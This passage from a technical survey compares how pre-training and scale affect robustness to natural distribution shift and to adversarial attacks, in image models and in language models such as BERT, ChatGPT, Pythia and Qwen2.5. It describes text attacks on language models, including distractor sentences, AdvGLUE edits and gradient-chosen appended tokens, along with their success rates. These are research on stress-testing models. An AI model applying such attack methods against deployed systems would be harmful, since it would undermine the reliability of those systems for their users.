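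Measured robustness also depends on the choice of attack. In Malik and colleagues' tests, a single Auto-PGD attack lowered the VQAv2 accuracy of LLaVA with ordinary CLIP from 75.5% to 28.4% at 4/255 and to 26.3% at 8/255, while the combined attack reduced it to zero at 8/255. A smaller drop for Llama 3.2 Vision under plain PGD could therefore mean that the attack worked less well on that model, rather than that its answers are harder to change. To isolate the effect of training scale, researchers would need to train the same architecture on different amounts of data from one source, then run the same strong attacks on each version.

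## Pre-trained language models on shifted and adversarial text

Nearly all modern language models start with self-supervised pre-training, in which they learn to predict missing or upcoming words in large collections of text. Developers then adapt them to tasks such as classifying reviews or answering questions. In images, pre-training helps mainly with natural shift. The evidence for text is thinner and doesn't clearly show the same pattern, partly because most of the attacks used are much weaker than PGD.

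### What replaces the ε-ball

An attack can change every pixel in an image by a small amount, such as 4/255, but it cannot change a word that way. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) describes language as discrete, constrained by meaning and highly sensitive to tokenization, the splitting of text into the words and word fragments that a model reads.

Researchers therefore have to define text attacks by a list of permitted edits instead of a distance. Depending on the study, the attacker may misspell words, replace them, insert a distracting sentence or append a fixed number of tokens. Limiting the number of edits doesn't guarantee that the original label still applies. Replacing "good" with "bad" changes one word of a review and reverses its label, whereas a change of 4/255 per pixel almost never alters what a photograph shows. Researchers have to check separately that the edited text keeps its meaning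 and still reads naturally.

Nobody can convert a text attack budget into an image attack budget. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an attacker who may append ten of them has about $10^{47}$ possible strings, and a reader would notice almost any of them. An attacker with an image budget of 4/255 can change every pixel, but people would barely see the difference. A 20% attack success rate therefore doesn't indicate the same robustness in text as in images. We can only compare models that face the same attack, and then ask whether pre-training or scale helps in both fields.

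### Training on one source and testing on another

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained models on text from one source and tested them on text from another. They used seven datasets:

- SST-2 has short film reviews by experts, and IMDb has long ones by ordinary viewers.
- Yelp's restaurant reviews divide by cuisine, and Amazon's product reviews by category.
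- STS-B asks how similar two sentences are, using news text and captions.
- ReCoRD tests reading comprehension on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.
- MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, using telephone calls, letters and face-to-face conversations.

The 13 models ranged from a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, to pre-trained transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa. Intermediate models, such as the ConvNet in the table, started with pre-trained vectors for single words but learned to combine them from the task data alone. Each cell gives the score on the training source, then on the new source. STS-B scores are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100, and the others are accuracies.

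| Training source → new source | ConvNet | BERT Base | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb → SST-2 | 91.0 → 83.0 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| SST-2 → IMDb | 85.3 → 81.0 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 93.6 → 88.3 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
| Yelp, American → Chinese | 89.6 → 88.6 | 90.8 → 91.0 | 91.0 → 90.6 | 93.0 → 90.8 |
| STS-B, image captions → video captions | 81.8 → 62.0 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 92.8 → 90.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
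| STS-B, headlines → other news | 67.4 → 9.8 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 88.3 → 63.6 | 91.3 → 75.5 |

Pre-training helped greatly on STS-B, where the ConvNet lost almost all of its ability to judge the similarity of news sentences. It made little difference to the performance drops on Yelp, because most models handled a change of cuisine well.

Better overall accuracy could explain some of these gains. Hendrycks and colleagues call this explanation flawed, since higher accuracy doesn't automatically narrow the gap between sources. The first row of the table seems to support them, because the ConvNet and BERT Base have nearly the same accuracy on IMDb but BERT Base is 4.6 points better on SST-2. However, BERT Base is also 6.6 points better on SST-2 when both models are trained on it, so it is better at short reviews in a way that its IMDb accuracy doesn't show. Shi and colleagues made a similar objection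 to CLIP's effective robustness, that accuracy on a single clean test set can understate a model's general ability.

The ReCoRD results have a different problem, which is that most of the apparent effect of the shift was a difference in difficulty. An older reading-comprehension model trained on CNN articles lost 9.3 points on the Daily Mail, and BERT Base lost 6.6. But the Daily Mail questions are harder for every model except RoBERTa, even for models trained on the Daily Mail. On those questions, the older model scored only 1.1 points lower when trained on CNN instead of the Daily Mail, and BERT Base scored 1.5 points lower, so pre-training didn't reduce the rest of the effect.

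Larger models weren't more robust to these shifts. Over the four STS-B pairs, BERT Base lost an average of 8 points and BERT Large lost 11. RoBERTa, which was trained on more text than BERT, lost about 6. Hendrycks and colleagues take this as evidence that larger and more diverse pre-training data can help, though RoBERTa and BERT also differ in other ways. The amount of text can't be the only factor, because models built on GloVe word vectors were usually less robust even though GloVe was trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on 3 billion.

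Hendrycks and colleagues write, in a passage about adversarial examples, that pre-trained transformers are far more robust than earlier models, but all their evidence concerns natural shift, and the study includes no attacks.

### Question answering

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) controlled the source of the text more carefully. SQuAD is a standard benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages, and each answer is a span of words from the passage. They repeated its collection process on new Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, with about 8,000 to 10,000 questions per source. They then tested more than 100 existing SQuAD models.

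The F1 score measures how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one. On new Wikipedia articles, the models scored about the same as before. Their scores fell by an average of 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon, while human scores fell by at most 3.0. The table shows some of the Amazon results. BiDAF is an older model, while BERT and XLNet are pre-trained transformers.

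| System | SQuAD | Amazon reviews | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 13.4 |
| XLNet-123, a variant | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 |
| People | 95.1 | 92.1 | 3.0 |

BERT-Large scores 24.6 points higher than BiDAF on Amazon reviews. As in ImageNet, scores on the original test predict scores on the shifted one, and the line for Amazon has a slope of 0.95 on the probit scale. Following that slope from BiDAF's scores to BERT-Large's SQuAD score gives a predicted Amazon score of about 79.6, which is 1.2 points below the actual score. Pre-training therefore came with much higher scores on Amazon reviews but little effective robustness.

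The line may understate the benefit of pre-training, because Miller and colleagues fitted it to all the models, including the pre-trained ones. If pre-training made the best models more robust, it could make the line steeper without putting those models above it. It would be a stronger test to fit the line only to models without pre-training, much as Taori and colleagues used only standard models for ImageNet.

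Training on more question-answering datasets sometimes put models above the line. Miller and colleagues tested models from a competition whose entrants all trained on six such datasets, including SQuAD. The best model was substantially above the line on Reddit and Amazon, but many others were close to it, and all scored well below people.

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) ran a larger study, *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, covering more than 350 models and 16 datasets. They found that performance on the original distribution alone often determined performance under shift. However, models used zero-shot or with a few examples in the prompt were more robust than fully fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning on ImageNet removed much of CLIP's effective robustness, so results from the fine-tuned models in the two 2020 studies may likewise understate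 how much pre-training can improve robustness.

### The same question-answering models under attack

Miller and colleagues also tested their models on AddSent, an attack that adds a distracting sentence to the passage without contradicting the correct answer. Each question comes with up to five such sentences, and the attack uses the one that hurts the model most. Each extra point on SQuAD came with about 1.5 more points under AddSent, compared with 1.4 on Amazon reviews and 1.2 on Reddit. On the probit scale, the slopes for AddSent and Amazon were almost equal, at 0.99 and 0.95.

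This differs from the image results, where undefended networks had almost no accuracy under strong attacks even with better pre-training. The likely reason is that AddSent is a weak attack, searching at most five sentences per question, while PGD searches the whole ε-ball. Choosing one of the five sentences at random, without any search, gave a similar slope (1.48). On the probit scale, SQuAD performance explained 82% of the variation in performance under AddSent, compared with 94% to 99% under natural shift on the four new test sets. So performance under even this weak attack depends partly on something that ordinary test scores don't capture.

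### ChatGPT on both kinds of test

In *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and nine other models zero-shot on adversarial and shifted text. The adversarial text came from five AdvGLUE tasks and ANLI, a set of difficult inference questions. AdvGLUE applies 14 kinds of text attack to the older GLUE benchmark, according to *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025). The shifted text was product reviews from Flipkart and medical diagnosis dialogues from DDXPlus.

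Wang and colleagues call their adversarial measure the attack success rate, but it appears to be the ordinary error rate, which would include mistakes that a model would have made without any attack. Almost all the AdvGLUE rates correspond to a whole number of errors on the full test set (for example, ChatGPT's 39.9% on SST-2 is 59 of 148). In the table, lower is better for AdvGLUE and ANLI, and higher is better for the F1 scores on Flipkart and DDXPlus.

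| Model | AdvGLUE, average error | ANLI, error | Flipkart, F1 | DDXPlus, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 53.3% | 66.7% | 20.0 | 4.0 |
| DeBERTa-L (435 million parameters) | 55.6% | 69.3% | 60.6 | 4.5 |
| BLOOM (176 billion) | 57.6% | 66.5% | 28.0 | 0.1 |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | 42.0% | 68.8% | 57.5 | 18.9 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 43.5% | 62.9% | 57.3 | 19.6 |
| ChatGPT | 29.9% | 55.3% | 60.6 | 20.2 |

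ChatGPT's gains over text-davinci-002 were larger on adversarial text than on shifted text. Its error was 12 points lower on AdvGLUE and 13.5 lower on ANLI, while its F1 score was only 3.1 points higher on Flipkart and 1.3 higher on DDXPlus. Image models usually show the opposite pattern. Size alone doesn't explain the results, since BLOOM did no better than guessing on AdvGLUE and much worse than the far smaller DeBERTa-L on Flipkart.

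This is weak evidence of a gain in adversarial robustness, because both adversarial datasets are older than ChatGPT, so nobody searched for edits that would make ChatGPT fail. The datasets are more like ImageNet-A, a fixed set of images chosen against an earlier model, than like PGD. The error rates also don't distinguish a model that an attack has fooled from one that can't do the task. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, has the same scores as BLOOM on AdvGLUE's five tasks, ANLI and Flipkart. Perhaps both models gave a single answer to nearly every question in a task, in which case their scores don't measure robustness.

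ChatGPT may also have been trained on the test data. To reduce this risk, Wang and colleagues chose shifted datasets released in 2022, after the period they believed its training data covered, but the adversarial datasets date from 2020 and 2021. They also say that ChatGPT may have been trained on all of GLUE. AdvGLUE consists of altered GLUE examples, so a model that had memorized the originals would have an advantage. The risk of leakage is therefore greater for the adversarial datasets, where ChatGPT gained more.

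Although the datasets are recent, neither may be much of a shift for ChatGPT because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, product reviews and medical dialogues are common on the web. The test sets are also small. DDXPlus has 100 examples, too few for a difference of 1.3 points to be meaningful.

### Larger classifiers under a real search

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned two families of pre-trained language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion), into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam and judging IMDb reviews. They attacked each model separately. Their main attack uses the model's gradients to choose ten tokens to append to each text, and the success rate counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack.

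Without adversarial training, larger models were sometimes harder to attack. On IMDb, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task of picking the longer of two words. For Qwen2.5, size seemed to help on IMDb and on judging whether a reply is harmless, but not on spam.

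The Pythia comparison isolates model size well because all the models were pre-trained on the same dataset. It doesn't test whether more pre-training data helps, and the study includes no classifier without pre-training. Qwen2.5 was pre-trained on about 60 times as many tokens as Pythia, but it also differs in design and later training. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's huge dataset, much of it written by larger models, is one reason its small and large versions differ less in robustness than Pythia's.

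Adversarial training worked far more reliably. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 attacks, successful or not, to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and clean texts. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation, and they kept any initial advantage but didn't extend it.

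This protection depended partly on where the attacker added the tokens. When they were near the end of the text instead of at the very end, the larger models kept most of their robustness and the smaller ones kept less. When they were at the beginning, no model was reliably robust. Scale therefore helped adversarial training carry over to a new attack only when that attack was similar to the one used in training.

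The study doesn't measure natural shift, so it can't show which kind of robustness benefits more from scale. As with images, adversarial training had a large, consistent effect, while the effect of scaling up ordinary models was uneven.

### Tests of newer models

Newer studies rarely test both natural shift and attacks designed for each model. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) covers both, but one of its two adversarial benchmarks tests paraphrases, noise and changes of style. It also assumes, without access to the training data, that the models were not trained on its shifted datasets. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark of defences against text attacks, excludes generative models such as Llama and ChatGPT because they do worse than smaller models on its unaltered classification tasks.

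Labels such as "out-of-distribution" also cover different kinds of test data. BOSS, a widely used benchmark of shifted text, includes a sentiment dataset whose creators used adversarial methods to find difficult examples (*Robustness in Large Language Models*, 2025). The test suite in *aiXamine* (2025) rewrites SST-2 sentences in unusual styles, for example by changing "do" to "doth". This synthetic shift is closer to ImageNet-C than to a new source of reviews.

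The most encouraging recent result is that models answer more consistently across changes in wording when they perform better on the task. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, tested nine models on six datasets. They presented each question in 24 ways, including paraphrases, different examples in the prompt and random added characters. A model counted as robust on a question only if all 24 answers agreed. Average performance explained 92.4% of the variation in this consistency. On IMDb, where every model was 95% to 97% accurate, models were fully consistent on 81% to 94% of questions.

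Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that robustness emerges once a model masters a task. Their baseline makes the result look more surprising than it is, because it assumes that a model's errors on the 24 versions of a question are independent, when an easy question usually stays easy after rephrasing. Performance also doesn't fully explain robustness. On a set of yes/no questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in performance but by 22 points in consistency (78% against 56%).

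None of the 24 versions comes from a search for wording that makes a particular model fail, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say their conclusions may not extend to strong adversarial attacks. In an earlier study, *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) tested more than 20 models and found that scale alone didn't make them adequately robust. They also warn that models can easily thwart current text attacks, so a good score may reflect a weak attack, as it did for the Instagram-trained image network.

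## Explanations for the difference between the two gains

In most of the image experiments, better pre-training improved robustness to natural shift but did little against adversarial attacks. The simplest explanation is that the pre-training data includes many natural shifts but no attacks on the model. A web-scale dataset contains sketches, cartoons and objects in odd places, so a test set of sketches is less of a shift for a model trained on that dataset than for one trained on ImageNet. The dataset can't contain perturbations computed against the model, because these depend on the model's weights, which don't exist until training begins.

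This explanation fits the findings that CLIP gains most on drawings and that most of its effective robustness disappears once the comparison corrects for its training data. It also fits Carmon and colleagues' result that half a million extra images gave no measurable robustness unless training included attacks.

In a more controlled example, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise and tested it on common corruptions (*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*). The table gives accuracy averaged over five severity levels of each corruption.

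| Training | Shot noise | Fog | Reduced contrast | All corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.3% | 90.4% | 92.2% | 76.3% |
| With Gaussian noise (σ = 0.1) | 91.8% | 71.5% | 58.9% | 81.2% |
| Adversarial | 82.8% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 80.9% |

Training on Gaussian noise improved results on shot noise, which looks similar, by more than 30 points, but worsened results on reduced contrast by more than 30. These shifts are synthetic, but the improvement was on test images that resembled the new training images, as we would expect if coverage explains the gain.

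Coverage can't be the whole explanation, though. The ResNet-50s that Çağatan and colleagues compared were all trained on the same images, yet some were much more robust to small perturbations than others. Coverage also doesn't explain why such faint changes make networks fail. Unfamiliarity alone isn't enough, because networks handle random noise of the same size well without having trained on it.

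### Why the worst direction is so much worse than a random one

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that even a linear classifier has this weakness. Suppose a classifier is right when its score $w\cdot x$ is positive. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$, and a 224 by 224 pixel colour image has $d = 3\times224^2 = 150{,}528$ inputs to perturb.

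If every input moves up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, most of the effects cancel. The change in the score has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. The worst perturbation, as in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, lowers the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. For Gaussian weights with standard deviation $s$, $\|w\|_2$ is about $s\sqrt d$ and $\|w\|_1$ is about $sd\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so

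$$\frac{\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\varepsilon\|w\|_2} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi}} \approx 310.$$

For example, suppose an image has a score of 1 and random perturbations of size 4/255 typically move the score by 0.1. Changing the answer would take a random perturbation ten standard deviations from the mean, which essentially never happens. The worst perturbation of the same size moves the score by 31, so a worst-case perturbation of only 0.13/255 is enough to change the answer.

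The ratio depends only on how evenly the weights are spread over the inputs. It is 1 if a single input matters and 388 if all the weights have the same size. A linear classifier that uses the whole image will therefore have a ratio in the hundreds, however many images it was trained on. Natural shifts can be much larger than these perturbations, but nobody chooses them to line up with the weights. A classifier can therefore become more accurate under natural shifts while remaining easy to attack.

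High dimension alone doesn't make a classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that a small perturbation can flip a linear classifier's prediction when $|w\cdot x|$ is much smaller than $\|w\|$, but that it counts as adversarial only if the true label stays the same. If the classifier's weights pointed in the same direction as the true ones, any change that flipped the prediction would also flip the true label. More data could in principle align the classifier's weights with the true ones, as it does in the Gaussian model. The linear calculation explains why attacks are so much more damaging than noise, but not why large datasets haven't removed the vulnerability.

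### What carries over to deep networks

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted. Part of it carries over to deep networks. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extended the relation between random and worst-case perturbations from linear to nonlinear classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derived bounds on how much random noise a classifier can withstand, based on the distance to the decision boundary. Linear classifiers with random weights can withstand noise of about $\sqrt d$ times that distance. The bounds also accurately predicted the robustness of deep image classifiers.

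The assumption that the network itself is linear holds up less well. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they follow one linear formula in each small region of the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where these regions begin and end along a line from an image to its FGSM adversarial example. The image and its adversarial example lay in different regions, and the line between them crossed more boundaries than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation.

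That conclusion may be too strong, because a path can cross many boundaries and still be nearly straight if the slope changes little at each one. A better test is whether the single step of FGSM does as well as the repeated steps of PGD, as it would against a linear classifier. In Rando and colleagues' experiments, FGSM did almost as well as PGD against the DINO transformer at 0.25/255. At about 8/255, PGD fooled the supervised transformer on nearly every image, while FGSM left it with some accuracy. The linear approximation seems good close to an image and poor further away.

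### Features that predict the label but break easily

A different explanation starts with the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that images contain faint patterns that really do predict the label, and that attacks work by changing these patterns. With two classes, $y=\pm1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the label on average, so that $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] \ge \rho$ for some $\rho>0$. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

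$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful in the ordinary sense but not in this stricter one. To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which they were the only useful features:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a new class, such as "cat".
2. Attack an ordinary network with a small perturbation until it classifies the image as a cat.
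3. Add the altered image to the new training set with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on this set, then test it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

The images in the new set look unchanged to a person, but their labels look wrong. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test sets. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones and is unrelated to ImageNet-R.

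| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, same new class for every image of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that relied on the visible dog would call every test dog a cat and get almost everything wrong. It could reach 43.7% only by using the faint patterns that the attack added. In the random version, visible features may account for a small part of the accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Goh that found some leakage of this kind.

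More pre-training data removes only the features that predicted the label by accident. If a faint pattern does go with cats, a larger sample provides better evidence for it, and ordinary training doesn't penalize using it. A broader dataset can also remove patterns that hold only in ImageNet. But a pattern can hold in every kind of photograph and still be easy to reverse by changing a few pixel values slightly. Kumano's example of a weak but very consistent feature is one such pattern, and there too only adversarial training lowered its weight.

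Adversarial examples probably have causes other than non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues note that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit these features, and networks trained on those examples don't generalize. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

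### Are these features useful to other training objectives?

If non-robust features are a real part of the data, they should also be useful to networks trained without labels. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) with SimCLR, MAE and a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. They extracted non-robust features from a supervised network, trained each kind of model on images containing only those features, and measured accuracy by linear probing. Relative usefulness is this accuracy divided by the accuracy after training on the original images.

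Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training objective. On CIFAR-10, the non-robust features had a relative usefulness of 0.433 for SimCLR and 0.307 for the worst of the four objectives, one of which was supervised learning. They report a value of 0.823 for the original supervised experiment. Features from an adversarially trained network never scored below 0.791. On Tiny ImageNet, the non-robust features scored 0.645 for supervised learning, 0.141 for the diffusion model and 0.074 for SimCLR.

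Self-supervised models have shortcuts of their own, so self-supervised pre-training does not necessarily produce robust networks. Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features from a SimCLR model and trained new networks on them. A new SimCLR model reached 60.0% on CIFAR-10, while a supervised network reached 18.7%. Changing the objective may just replace one set of fragile features with another, which would fit the small and inconsistent effects of self-supervision on accuracy under attack. The result for MAE is less clear, since its non-robust features gave 22.2% when used to train MAE and 21.7% when used to train SimCLR.

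Li and colleagues also found that attacks transfer poorly between objectives, even when the architecture is the same. Part of the poor transfer comes from how they ran the attack. Maximizing the full contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but pushing the representation away from its original position lowered it to 33.2%. However, Rando and colleagues' attacks on a DINO transformer transferred well to a supervised one.

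The reply doesn't undermine Ilyas and colleagues' account of why supervised classifiers are vulnerable, because a supervised classifier can use a pattern that predicts its labels whether or not that pattern also helps MAE. The reply casts more doubt on a second experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues built a training set containing only robust features and found that ordinary training on it produced a robust network. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, a supervised network trained on a set of this kind kept only about 12% accuracy. In a version that covered all four objectives, the worst kept 0.2%. Removing fragile features from the data therefore isn't enough to make a network robust, at least with the method that both papers used.

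### Noise and the distance to the nearest error

The explanations so far treat the two kinds of robustness as largely separate. Ford and colleagues argue that adversarial examples and errors on noisy images are the same phenomenon. Take a correctly classified image $x_0$ and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a linear classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies wrong, the $\ell_2$ distance from $x_0$ to the nearest error is exactly

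$$d(x_0,E) = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $E$ is the set of all misclassified inputs and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

If a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image at $\sigma = 0.1$, the linear prediction puts the nearest error 0.23 from that image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is more than 20 times as far away, at $0.1\sqrt{3072}\approx5.54$. Ford and colleagues measured the error rate under noise and the distance to the nearest error for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and most images were close to the linear prediction. Training on noise and adversarial training each increased both robustness to noise and the distance to the nearest error.

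As this link implies, a network that becomes more robust to noise also becomes harder to attack, but extremely slowly. The table applies the formula at $\sigma = 0.1$. The last column converts the distance into an $\ell_\infty$ budget for an ImageNet-sized image, using the ratio of 310 from the linear calculation.

| Error rate under noise | Distance to the nearest error ($\ell_2$) | Smallest successful $\ell_\infty$ perturbation |
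|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.13 | 0.11/255 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 0.19/255 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.25/255 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.48 | 0.39/255 |

Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million would be an enormous gain on any corruption benchmark, but it would only double the distance to the nearest error, and an attacker with a budget of 1/255 would still succeed easily. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with very heavy noise ($\sigma = 0.6$), the error rate would have to be below $10^{-15}$ before the nearest error was 5 units away. They find a change of that size almost imperceptible on ImageNet images.

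For a nonlinear network, low error under noise guarantees even less, because a small pocket of errors can lie close to the image where random noise will hardly ever hit it. Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for every classifier. Under Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ when the error rate $\mu$ is below one half. Because this is an upper limit, a network must make very few errors under noise to be robust to attacks on noisy images, but making few errors doesn't ensure that it is robust.

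The link also holds only for certain kinds of distortion. Adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 network much better on noise but worse on fog and contrast. An adversarially trained MNIST network even got worse under Gaussian noise, with accuracy falling from 96.9% to 78.2%, because it had learned to threshold pixel values and was far from linear. None of these tests involves natural shift. On ImageNetV2, which does, Taori and colleagues found almost no correlation between attack robustness and effective robustness.

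### When adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds

The two kinds of robustness can also conflict. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied what adversarial training does to natural robustness, first in linear regression. The output depends only on core features, such as the object itself. Spurious features, such as the background, are correlated with the core ones but have no effect of their own. For an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ under the $\ell_p$ norm, they show that the expected loss of a predictor with weights $\theta$ is

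$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,$$

where $\sigma_\theta$ is the standard deviation of the prediction error without an attack, $c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}$, $c_2=1-c_1^2$ and $1/p+1/q=1$. Adversarial training therefore has to keep both the ordinary error and the norm $\|\theta\|_q$ small.

Suppose a spurious feature is almost a copy of a core one. A predictor could put a weight of 1 on the core feature or 0.5 on each, with nearly the same ordinary error. Against an $\ell_2$ attack, using both features reduces the relevant norm from 1 to 0.71, because the attacker has to split the budget. Against an $\ell_\infty$ attack, $q=1$ and the norm is 1 either way. But if the spurious feature is three times as large, a weight of one-third on it alone gives about the same prediction and reduces the norm to one-third. In both cases, the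 predictor that uses the spurious feature does worse once a shift breaks the correlation.

This complements the account by Ilyas and colleagues. An object's typical background is hard to erase with a small perturbation but misleading in a new setting. A faint texture may be reliable in every setting but is easy to erase. Diverse training data discourages reliance on the background, and adversarial training discourages reliance on the texture, but neither necessarily does both.

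The theory assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input and ignores errors from a limited training set. To see whether the effect occurs in real networks, Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 ResNets that were adversarially trained, ten with $\ell_2$ attacks and ten with $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to clean accuracy was roughly the same across the models. On ObjectNet, which changes the background and viewpoint, the ratio was lower for adversarially trained networks.

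Comparing ratios doesn't fully control for the networks' lower clean accuracy, although Moayeri and colleagues say it does. On ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues' linear fit predicts that a model with 76% clean accuracy keeps 84% of that accuracy, while one with 56% keeps only 75%, even if both have the same effective robustness. If ObjectNet behaves similarly, some of the drop would occur in any classifier with lower clean accuracy.

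Their experiments with swapped backgrounds are better evidence. ImageNet-9 places objects on a background from another image of the same class or from a random class, and the background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two. Nine of the ten networks trained with $\ell_2$ attacks had a larger gap than the ordinary network of the same architecture, but only five of the ten trained with $\ell_\infty$ attacks did. The ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy when the background came from a random class, and the one trained with the strongest $\ell_2$ attacks lost 18.9%. On Waterbirds, which puts land birds over water and water birds over land, the gap grew for all ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the $\ell_\infty$ networks. The trade-off is therefore well supported for $\ell_2$ training but uncertain for $\ell_\infty$ training, which most of the experiments on pre-training used.

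A spurious feature can even make an ordinary network harder to attack. Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images a red or green tint that usually matched the class, then trained networks on them without adversarial training. When the test images had the same tints, a stronger link between tint and class raised accuracy under attack up to four times as much as clean accuracy. The tint changed one colour channel by a quarter of its range, so a small perturbation could hardly hide it.
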